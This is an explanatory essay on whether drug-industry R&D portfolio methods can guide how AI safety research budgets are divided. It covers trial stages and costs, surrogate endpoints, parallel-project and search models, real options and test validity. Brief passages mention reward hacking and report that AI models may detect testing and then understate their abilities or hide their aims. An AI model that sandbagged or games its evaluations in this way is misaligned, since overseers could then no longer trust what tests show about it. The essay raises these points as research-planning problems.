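# Corporate and pharmaceutical R&amp;D portfolio management as a model for allocating AI safety research

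## Research portfolios, drug pipelines and safety agendas: the basic concepts

R&D portfolio management means dividing a research and development budget among many projects with uncertain results, and adjusting the split as results come in. Large companies have done this for decades. Drug companies have left some of the fullest records, because most of the drugs they test fail and the failures are expensive. Company methods include staged reviews, budgets based on known failure rates, valuation techniques from finance, fixed budget shares for different kinds of work, competing teams inside one company, and venture-style bets on rare large successes.

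AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. The organizations that do it include teams inside AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Like corporate and pharmaceutical R&D departments, they have more plausible lines of work than they can pursue, and much of what they pursue may produce nothing useful. Whether those departments' methods would help safety researchers depends largely on how much each method relies on eventually learning whether a project worked.

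### One drug candidate, from target to market

A project to develop a pill for high blood pressure begins with a target, usually a protein that biologists believe plays a part in the disease. Chemists look for compounds that act on the target, improve the best of them, and test the resulting candidate on cells and animals to find workable doses and signs of poisoning. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a cost study for the US health department, counts all of this as the nonclinical stage. Until the end of this stage, the company alone decides whether to continue.

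To give the pill to people, the company must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to respond, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. They can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, if, for example, the risk to participants is unreasonable or the application gives too little information about it, but holds are rare. In September the FDA (2026) issued a rule clarifying that companies may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models, where suitable, as well as animal tests for the safety evidence in the application.

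Three phases of human trials follow. In Phase I, doctors give the pill to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates and what the side effects are. Phase II tests it in patients with the disease. The FDA's guide describes these trials as too small to show whether the drug is beneficial, but they often give the company its first serious hint of whether it works. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) report in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* that candidates that fail before or during Phase I mostly fail on safety, while those that fail in Phases II and III commonly fail because they don't work. Phase III is the large and expensive test of whether patients benefit. The company can stop at any point for any reason, including a change of strategy or a poor sales forecast, and the FDA can stop a trial to protect patients.

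Then the FDA approves the drug or refuses it. The agency long expected two convincing trials, and its guide still calls for two. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argued for ending what they called the two-trial dogma, and the FDA followed with draft guidance in June. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the draft allows a single good trial if other evidence confirms it, and the less persuasive the trial, the stronger that evidence has to be. After approval, doctors decide whether to prescribe the drug, and patients and insurers decide whether to pay for it.

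*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives average costs for the stages, in 2018 dollars. The participant numbers below come from the FDA's guide.

| Stage | Participants | Mean length | Mean spending per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | none | 31 months | $11.8 million |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 28 months | $7.1 million |
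| Phase II | up to several hundred | 34 months | $21.0 million |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 38 months | $89.3 million |
| FDA review | none | 16 months | $2.6 million |

Adding up the lengths of the phases overstates the total time, because companies often start one phase before the previous one has ended. Adding up the costs per candidate understates the cost of an approved drug, because it leaves out spending on candidates that failed. Sertkaya and colleagues therefore divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a candidate entering it will reach the market. For the nonclinical stage that chance is 8.5%, so the cost per approved drug is $11.8 million ÷ 0.085, or about $139 million. For Phase III the chance is about 58%, which gives $154 million. The nonclinical stage costs less than a seventh as much as Phase III per candidate, but nearly as much per approved drug.

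Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the average outlay on a successful drug, including studies after approval, is $172.7 million. The figure rises to $515.8 million when they include the cost of failures, and to $879.3 million when they also add the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Costs vary widely between drugs. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, put the mean at $1.31 billion and the median at $708 million, so a few very expensive drugs raise the mean.

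### Clinical and surrogate endpoints

Before a trial starts, the company must define what would count as success. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the official US glossary, defines an endpoint as a precisely specified variable that reflects an outcome of interest and that statisticians analyse to answer a particular question. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients in itself: how they feel, how they function, or whether they survive. For the pill, it would be the number of strokes and heart attacks.

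Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, because outcomes such as strokes accumulate slowly. EUPATI's *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, uses blood pressure as its example. Patients may not care about blood pressure itself, but it is a risk factor for strokes and heart attacks.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by the evidence for them. A *validated* surrogate has strong evidence, including clinical data, that an effect on the measure predicts a specific benefit. A *reasonably likely* surrogate is supported by a strong biological or epidemiological argument but lacks enough clinical data to validate it. Regulators may accept this kind of surrogate for early approval of drugs against serious diseases, and have required follow-up trials to confirm the benefit. A *candidate* surrogate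 is still under evaluation.

A proxy measure can be validated only where somebody has measured both the proxy and the outcome it is meant to predict. Doctors trust blood pressure as a predictor of stroke because many earlier studies recorded patients' blood pressure and counted their strokes.

### Why companies judge projects together

A portfolio is a set of projects funded from one budget and judged together rather than individually. In *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, Cooper and Sommer (2023) distinguish "do projects right", which concerns execution, from "do the right projects", which concerns portfolio management. Managers add, speed up, slow down and cancel projects as information arrives. In principle, they base these decisions only on a project's prospects, not on the money already spent on it.

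The simplest argument for a portfolio is that it lowers the chance of every project failing. If each candidate has an 8.5% chance of reaching the market and the chances are independent, a company with ten candidates has a 41% chance that all of them fail (0.915 to the tenth power). With fifty, the chance is about 1%. Schuhmacher and colleagues likewise argue that a portfolio has to be large enough for the successes to cover the failures. The largest companies had more than 150 drugs in development in the mid-2010s, and GSK had 261. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes independence. Fifty drugs that all depend on one mistaken theory of a disease would fail together, so they would protect the company little more than a single drug would.

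Projects also compete for the same staff and money. Cooper and Sommer recommend ranking them by a "productivity index", a project's expected future value divided by the amount it needs of the scarcest resource, usually working days or dollars. A project can be worth doing on its own and still lose its place to one that yields more per day of work. Stopping a project early is then a gain because it frees people for something better. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite one set of drug projects in which the average time before companies abandoned a failing candidate fell from 4.7 years to 3.3.

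### What a safety organization has to divide

The nearest equivalent of a drug project is a research agenda, a sustained line of safety research with its own methods and account of how it would reduce risk. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out an early and influential one. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), this agenda organized technical work around five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

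Three agendas give an idea of the range today:

- **Mechanistic interpretability** is the study of the computations inside a neural network, in the hope of predicting and controlling what the network does.
- **Scalable oversight** is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, often with the help of other models.
- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

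Unlike a drug, each of these covers more than one project. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) divides mechanistic interpretability alone into six orientations with different goals and assumptions. Researchers in one want a complete account of how a model works, while those in another are satisfied with whatever helps on a practical test task. A funder who decides to support interpretability has not yet chosen among these orientations. The survey's central question is whether understanding models makes them safer at all, and it lists the diversion of resources from other approaches as one of the field's risks.

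Researchers, computing power, access to models and time are all scarce. Money can at least partly relieve shortages of the first two, but AI companies control their strongest models, and an outside group may be unable to study them on any budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes secure access for independent third parties among its priorities. It also describes AI capabilities as rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks, so work that finishes late may lose much of its value. Human attention is also becoming a bottleneck as AI systems do more of the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research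 produces.

With these resources a safety organization can fill in the denominator of the productivity index, but the numerator is harder. Companies get the numerator wrong too. Cooper and Sommer report that at Procter & Gamble, a firm good at developing products, forecasts of a product's value averaged less than half its actual value. But the company could discover the error because the products went on sale.

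### The two side by side

Comparisons between AI and pharmaceuticals usually treat the AI model as the equivalent of the drug. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, does this. The physician roughly estimates that quality and safety measures account for 50 to 90% of drug development budgets, compared with low single-digit percentages at AI companies. These figures concern how a company tests its product. When the question is how to divide a research budget, the research agenda is the equivalent of the drug.

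| | Drug project | Safety agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of choice | One compound for one disease | A line of research whose boundaries researchers can redraw |
| Cost of a trial | About $89 million for Phase III | From a few weeks of one person's time to a large training run, and neither tests the final outcome |
| Time to a result | Years, on a planned schedule | Often weeks or months for an experiment, with no date for the outcome that matters |
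| Who observes success | Trial doctors and the regulator, then buyers | Other researchers assess the experiments; perhaps nobody sees the failure that did not happen |
| What happens to a failed project | The company stops it and moves the money | Often no single result marks the failure, so the work may shrink, change its aim or carry on |

The last two rows show the central difference. A drug company learns from a clinical endpoint whether its drug helps patients, and then from the market whether anyone will pay for it. A safety agenda aims to prevent failures in future AI systems, many of which nobody has built yet. If no failure occurs, the agenda may have worked, but the danger may also never have been real, or some other precaution may have removed it. If a failure does occur, the people setting the budget may find out too late to use the information.

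A blood-pressure pill is meant to prevent strokes, and a trial can measure how many it prevents by comparing two large groups of similar patients, only one of which takes the pill. Safety research on future systems has neither a large number of similar cases nor an untreated group, so the harms it prevents cannot be measured this way.

Testers need many trials to rule out even a fairly low rate of harm. Suppose they make *n* independent attempts to produce some harm and all of them fail. The highest rate *p* compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* applies this to misuse. If each attempt is a team with a million dollars to spend on extracting dangerous help from a model,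 the trial costs about $3 billion. Such a trial is expensive but conceivable, since the model exists and the teams can be hired. Testers can't run a similar trial on a future in which a much more capable system is running large parts of the economy, because they can't create 3,000 copies of that future.

AI testers face a further complication that drug testers do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes models that can tell when they are being tested and may then understate their abilities or hide their aims. If they do, their behavior in the laboratory is no longer a fair sample of their behavior outside it.

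Most measures in safety research are what drug trials call candidate surrogates. An interpretability team can show that its method finds a known feature of a model, and an evaluation team can show that a model refuses dangerous requests in a test. Either result may well predict safety in later systems, but nobody has yet been able to record both the measure and the outcome in enough cases to check. Information about which methods companies adopt is a poor substitute for that data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production, while the Singapore document reports that such companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally. Both can be true if the companies use simpler arrangements than the ones researchers have designed. A funder cannot tell from either report whether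 the oversight works, and the Singapore document warns that human operators may struggle to verify it.

The contrast is smaller for work against harms that already occur, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. That work can draw on a record of incidents, and a company could compare incidents before and after it introduces a safeguard. The contrast is largest for agendas concerned with systems that do not exist yet. There, researchers are trying to build partial substitutes for this evidence, such as experiments in which they plant the answer in advance.

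### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the allocation methods varies in quality. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, but testing those assumptions requires outside data. Surveys cover many companies, but they rely on managers' accounts of their own practice, and a company may have adopted a fashionable method because it was already doing well. Pipeline statistics are more reliable because they count what happened to thousands of drugs, though nobody knows how the candidates that companies abandoned would have done. Case histories describe the reasoning behind decisions, but their writers usually chose the companies knowing how those decisions turned out.

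Investment returns measure success in money, so they are precise but hard to apply to a field without sales. Tests of expert judgement compare reviewers' scores with projects' later outcomes, but often use citations to measure those outcomes, and citations are themselves a surrogate. The history of a research field can show that researchers crowded onto one idea for decades, but not what they would have found if they had spread their effort differently. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for only some researchers, give better evidence of cause and effect. Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence, though only about the artificial problems that researchers set in them. The public record of safety organizations shows which agendas they announced, and much less often which ones they turned down or why.

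## Economic models: parallel projects, the order of search and the option to stop

### Parallel projects

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) examines when it is worth paying several teams to solve the same problem. Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organization that was studying how the US Air Force developed its weapons. Nelson concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

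As with a company's drug candidates, the gain from running projects in parallel depends on how independent they are. Five independent projects with a 20% chance of success each give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one works, but if all five succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%.

Most portfolios lie in between. Suppose five research agendas share a premise that has a 50% chance of being true. Each agenda has a 40% chance of working if the premise is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 46%, and adding more agendas built on the same premise can never raise it above 50%. A sixth agenda of the same kind adds 1.6 percentage points, while an unrelated agenda with only a 10% chance of working adds 5.4 points. A funder can therefore gain more from a weaker idea that rests on different assumptions than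 from a stronger one that shares the same premise.

Nelson's best-known example, from a 1961 article, is a new fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) reworks it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the most promising. The last column below adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million a month.

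| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

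Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson did not consider. It has the lowest cost if time does not matter, and it remains the best plan until a month's delay costs about $0.5 million. Above that, the Air Force should build prototypes in parallel.

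All this depends on the test flights. If they revealed nothing, the Air Force would have to choose among the three prototypes at random, and would spend $110 million on average to get a fighter no sooner than it would with one prototype. Parallel work is worthwhile only if somebody can tell which project succeeded, or if the sponsor can use all the results together.

Scherer also simulated a search in which each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments must run at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, the sponsor can cancel the second if the first succeeds, so the most profitable plan allows up to 174 experiments and gives an 83% chance of success. A second round raised profits substantially, but third and fourth rounds added little. Choosing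 the right total number of experiments mattered much more than scheduling them well.

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of parallel projects. Scherer recounts that the US government backed five ways of producing the fissile material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but it proved unworkable, and the government canceled its production plant within a year. A program that had funded only the centrifuge would have lost that year. This is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. It was also unusually easy to judge, since engineers could measure how much material each method produced.

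### Which project to try first

When there is less hurry, a funder can wait for one project's result before paying for the next project. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order. In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each of which holds an unknown prize and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best prize.

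Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, *z*. Leaving out interest, it is the number that solves

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *x* is the unknown prize and E means the expected value. Suppose Pandora already holds a prize worth *z*. Opening the box helps her only if *x* turns out to be larger, and *z* is the point at which the expected improvement just covers the cost. She should open the box with the highest *z* first, and stop when her best prize is worth more than the *z* of every box still closed.

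Suppose a safe project and a long shot each cost 20. The safe project has a 50% chance of paying 100, so its expected profit is 30. The long shot has a 20% chance of paying 240, so its expected profit is 28. The safe project's *z* solves 20 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), which gives 60. The long shot's *z* solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − *z*), which gives 140. The long shot goes first because its *z* is higher, even though its expected profit is slightly lower.

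The reason is that a success with the long shot ends the search. A funder who starts with the safe project always goes on to try the long shot, because even a payoff of 100 is below 140, and so spends 40. A funder who starts with the long shot has a 20% chance of not needing the safe project, and so spends 36 on average. The expected payoff is 88 either way, so starting with the long shot is worth 52 and starting with the safe project is worth 48.

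The gain from choosing the better order can be much smaller. In Weitzman's own example, the rule starts with the technology that costs more, takes longer, and has a lower and more variable expected payoff. That order is worth 56.3, less than 1% more than the 55.9 from the reverse order. Errors in a funder's probability estimates would usually matter more than this difference.

The long shot also loses its advantage if every project aims at the same prize. The reservation value is then the prize minus *c*/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success, so the searcher should start with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. If a safety funder sees each agenda as another attempt at one fixed problem, Weitzman's model gives no reason to favor the unlikely ones. The argument for long shots depends on a larger payoff if they work, such as a method that would still be effective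 on much more capable systems.

Weitzman acknowledged the model's limits. Pandora learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one, can't abandon a box halfway, and can't open two at once. Later economists relaxed some of the model's assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the best order under a large class of rules for learning during the search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let Pandora take a box without looking inside, and found that both the order and the stopping point can change.

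Doval's version is closer to safety research, where a developer may adopt a method without first confirming that it works. But both models assume that opening a box reveals its contents, and finishing a safety project seldom reveals how much harm it will prevent.

### The value of being able to stop

A drug company that starts a Phase I trial buys the right to continue if the results are good, without committing itself to Phase III. This is like a call option in finance, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. In *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), Stewart Myers observed that many of a company's opportunities for growth have the same form, and called them "real options". The term now covers any right to continue, expand, delay or stop an investment after learning more.

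Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, applied the idea to research in stages. Their sponsor pays as the work proceeds, collects the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any time. They assumed that the estimated benefit follows a normal distribution and that uncertainty about it shrinks in step with the remaining cost. It can then be right to continue even when the expected benefit is negative before counting the remaining costs. This happens once the standard deviation of the benefit exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost. Continuing can be worthwhile because the sponsor is paying to find out whether the project is one of the good ones, and will stop if it isn't.

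In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this model to data available in 1980 to ask whether the US government should pay to develop liquid fuel from coal. In their base case, a $10 billion program was worth continuing even if the fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. If the government had to commit to the whole program at the outset, the program would be worthwhile only if the fuel looked likely to be cheaper than oil.

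In the synfuel model, uncertainty adds value only to the extent that the program will remove it. Uncertainty that would remain after all the money is spent has no effect on the decision. Advocates of a speculative safety agenda sometimes cite its unknown value as a reason to fund it, which on this model holds only if the research will show how valuable the agenda is.

### A worked example

Suppose a project's first stage costs 10, its second costs 90, and it has a 20% chance of paying 400 at the end. A sponsor who commits to both stages spends 100 for an expected payoff of 80, an expected loss of 20.

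Suppose the sponsor could decide about the second stage after seeing the results of the first. If those results showed for certain whether the project would work, the sponsor would continue only in the 20% of cases where it would succeed. The project's value would then be 0.2 × (400 − 90) − 10 = 52.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the first stage gives a positive result for 80% of projects that would work and 30% of those that would not. The chance of a positive result is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. Among projects with a positive result, 0.16 ÷ 0.40, or 40%, will work. Continuing with such a project is worth 0.4 × 400 − 90, or 70. Since a positive result occurs 40% of the time, the plan is worth 28 minus the 10 spent on the first stage, or 18. After a negative result only about 7% of projects would work, so the sponsor stops.

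If the first-stage result carries no information, the chance of success remains 20%. The second stage would then cost 90 for an expected payoff of 80, so the sponsor would stop after the first stage and is therefore better off not starting.

| What the first stage reveals | Value of the project | Smallest payoff that would justify starting |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor commits to both stages | −20 | 500 |
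| Perfect information | 52 | 140 |
| 80% true positives, 30% false positives | 18 | 287.5 |
| Nothing | 0 (do not start) | 500 |

The value of the option to stop depends on the quality of the information used to decide. If 80% of good projects pass the test, the project stops being worthwhile once more than 55% of bad projects pass too. A sponsor who believes the false positive rate is 30% when it is 70% will value each project at 18 but lose an average of about 11 on it. A drug company would notice the error because too many of its drugs would fail in Phase III, but a safety organization might never find out. The later section on test quality covers predictive validity, the correlation between a test's scores and the outcome that matters.

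Drug companies usually do this arithmetic using risk-adjusted net present value. They multiply each future cost and revenue by the chance that the project gets that far, then discount it for the time until it arrives. For the project with the imperfect test, the company has a 40% chance of spending the 90 and a 16% chance of receiving the 400, so the expected value before discounting is 64 − 36 − 10 = 18, as before. If the second stage begins after two years and the payoff comes after six, discounting at 10% a year turns the 18 into a loss of 3.6.

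Option valuation also allows for decisions that were not in the original plan. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* gives the examples of a trial that reveals another use for the drug and a new competitor that forces the company to revise its sales forecast.

### How many companies use option valuation

Merck was the best-known early user of real options. Judy Lewent, its chief financial officer from 1990 (Knowledge at Wharton, 2006), described the firm's approach in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1994. In *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making*, Bowman and Moskowitz (2001) examined a case in which Merck had used real options to justify a research investment. They found that the assumptions in standard option models can conflict with the conclusions of a strategic analysis, so users may often need a custom model. They suggested that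 this difficulty partly explained why the method had not spread further.

Hartmann and Hassan (2006), in *Application of real options analysis for pharmaceutical R&D project valuation*, surveyed leading international drug and biotech companies and found that roughly a quarter used real options analysis, mainly to supplement other methods. The figure is now 20 years old, and adoption does not prove that these companies chose better projects.

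Companies may follow options reasoning without using its formulas. McGrath and Nerkar (2001) studied 17 years of patents by US drug companies, focusing on the leading 31, and concluded that the firms' investments in new areas fitted options reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a company that starts small and expands what goes well will produce the same pattern whether or not it thinks in terms of options. A better test would be whether a company abandons projects earlier and more often than others do.

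### When should a project stop?

That test comes from Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, the main critique of applying the idea to research. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that its holder can't influence. Open-ended research has neither. A missed technical milestone shows only that the team failed with the time and money it had. The team might still succeed with more time, another method or another use for the technology. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

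Incentives make it harder to stop projects. An executive with 20 projects can treat each as an option, but a manager whose career depends on one of them may see stopping it as a personal defeat. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that kept going after everyone had agreed to end them. Standard option formulas can encourage this, because they assign a higher value to options that last longer.

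The value of 18 in the worked example assumes that the sponsor stops every project with a negative result. If it continues half of them, the value falls to −1. If it continues all of them, the value is −20, the same as without the option to stop.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the targets, deadlines and permitted changes of direction at the start. They accept that a strict rule could end a project that has failed at its original aim but found something better. Where the possible directions are very open, they suggest planning a sequence of experiments on the most promising paths instead of calculating an option value.

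In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied that stopping is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also change a project's scale or turn it to another use, so a project with a flexible agenda should have more option value, not less. They also objected that criteria fixed at the start reflect what the company knew then, when the purpose of the research was to learn. In *Real options pricing and organizations*, Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) argued that organizations develop rules of thumb to counter the biases that keep bad projects alive. Adner and Levinthal (2004) answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

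McGrath and colleagues are right that redirecting a project can be valuable. But a funder who includes the value of stopping in the budget has to be ready to stop projects, and if a team can always redefine its goal, the funder never reaches a point where it would stop. This is especially true of safety agendas, because researchers change their boundaries as they work. A workable compromise is to fix kill criteria for one version of an agenda and require the team to reapply in competition with other proposals if it wants to pursue a new version.

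A right to stop can also discipline researchers whom the funder can't observe closely. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) models a company that pays a biotech firm for research and fears that the firm will spend the money on other projects. If the company can't verify what the researchers do, its best contract lets it end the agreement and keep broad rights to the abandoned project. A safety funder can easily reserve the right to end a grant, but rights to the abandoned project would give it less leverage if the research is open for anyone to use.

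### Applying the models to safety research

Adner and Levinthal point out that even companies struggle to estimate the value of the underlying asset, its volatility, the cost of exercising the option and the time until it expires. Safety research has no traded value, so nobody could defend a figure for an agenda's value or volatility, and option-pricing formulas are of little use. In the worked example with the imperfect test, a funder need only judge whether success would be worth more than 287.5, or about three times the full cost of the project. Many funders could do that without putting a price on a prevented catastrophe. They would find the 80% and the 30% much harder to supply, because estimating a test's error rates requires projects whose true outcomes are known.

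Results that arrive late may lose their value, and Weitzman notes that a binding time limit shifts the best policy towards less risky projects. With time for only one of the two projects in the earlier example, the funder should pick the safe one, for an expected 30 against 28. But if the budget allows, it should run both at once, for an expected 48. That is 4 less than the 52 expected from trying them in the best order, but 18 more than from running the safe project alone. Under time pressure, a safety funder therefore has good reason to run more agendas in parallel than a company would.

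Waiting can still make sense for some work. The funder will learn more about which kinds of AI system companies will build even if it doesn't pay for that information, and a method designed for the wrong kind may be useless. The funder has to weigh the benefit of waiting against the risk of starting too late.

The models also assume that projects are substitutes. Two drugs for the same disease compete for the same prescriptions, and Pandora keeps only one prize. Safety agendas, however, often complement one another. A way of supervising a model is worth more if evaluations can show when the supervision fails. If five independent agendas each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%, but the chance that all five work is only 0.03%. When each safeguard removes part of the danger, the benefit lies between these extremes.

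Complementarity changes the best order too. Suppose two agendas cost 20 each, one has an 80% chance of working and the other 30%, and the payoff is 200. If either agenda alone can earn the payoff, Weitzman's rule puts the likelier one first. If both must work, the funder should start with the one more likely to fail, because its failure saves the cost of the other. That order has an expected net value of 22, compared with 12 for the reverse. A funder therefore has to decide which agendas are substitutes and which are complements before using any ranking rule.

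Research on tests is the clearest example of an agenda that raises the value of other agendas. In the worked example, a project with an uninformative first stage is worth nothing, while the same project with the imperfect test is worth 18. If ten such projects could use the test, it would add up to 180 to the portfolio's value, even though it makes no system safer by itself. The funder would get this value only if the test's error rates were as low as its designers believed.

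## How the quality of tests limits the choice of projects

In the worked example with an imperfect test, the funder needed two error rates to value a project. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe the quality of a test with one number, its predictive validity. In their model, this is the correlation across all candidates between the test score and the true value, such as how well a drug would work in patients. The test can be anything that helps a company decide which candidates to continue, including a chemical assay, an animal experiment or a committee's ranking.

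A reliable test can still have no predictive validity. If an experiment gives the same result every time but that result is unrelated to what happens in patients, repeating the experiment will not make it a better predictor.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose the true value *R* and the score *Y* both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. Then

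*R* = *ρY* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *e*

where *e* is random noise, unrelated to the score, that averages zero. A company that picks the highest scorer among *N* candidates can therefore expect a true value of *ρ* × *m*(*N*), where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from the normal distribution. This maximum is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

If a company picks the candidate that scores highest out of 100, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the chosen project's expected value is about 1.25 standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, it is only 1.16. A company with the weaker test would need about 40,000 candidates to match the company with the better one.

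| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

The expected value rises in proportion to the correlation but very slowly with the number of candidates, because *m*(*N*) grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *N*. Choosing from 10 candidates with a correlation of 0.8 gives a higher expected value than choosing from 10,000 with a correlation of 0.3.

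Scannell and Bosley mostly use a different measure, the share of selected candidates that are truly good enough. They find that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company selects the top one in 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of good selections from 5% to 10%. At a correlation of 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement. Testing more candidates helps when the test is very good and good candidates are very rare, but it has almost no effect when the correlation is close to zero.

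Adding more tests is an imperfect substitute for a better one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A company using one test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. A second test can make the selection worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome, so agreement between two tests is poor evidence that either is valid.

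### Good and bad tests in drug research

The review by Scannell and colleagues compares an older and a newer way of searching for antibacterial drugs. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes at most, partly on infected mice, and found the first sulfa drug. The compound that protected the mice had no effect on bacteria in a culture dish, because it works only after the body has converted it into its active form. By 1995 the industry had moved to testing huge chemical libraries against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns, with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into clinical trials. Many of the compounds that acted on an isolated protein probably could not get into a living bacterium and stay there.

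Scannell and colleagues calculate that, on their assumptions, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 has roughly a 10% chance of working, compared with 2% for the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. The two correlations are illustrative, since nobody measured them. The later companies also had a harder aim, which was to find drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria, and their chemical libraries were poorly suited to it. But the industry had found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests much like Domagk's.

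Stroke researchers, for example, kept using poor tests. By 2007, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animals with strokes, and researchers had tried 97 of them in patients. Only two clearly worked. Researchers testing one of the failed drugs, tirilazad, typically gave it to animals 10 minutes after the stroke began, but to patients five hours after.

A test can be useful without being realistic in every respect. Researchers isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in the laboratory. A decade later they built "replicons", shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cells without producing the whole virus. Replicons leave out much of the virus's life cycle but include the machinery that the new drugs had to block. Drug companies used them to develop the entire first wave of direct-acting hepatitis C drugs, which cure most patients.

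A test can also predict well in only some cases. For decades cancer researchers tried drugs on fast-growing cell lines. The drugs they found worked well against some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukemias, and much less well against most other cancers. Scannell and colleagues call the range of cases in which a test predicts well its "domain of validity".

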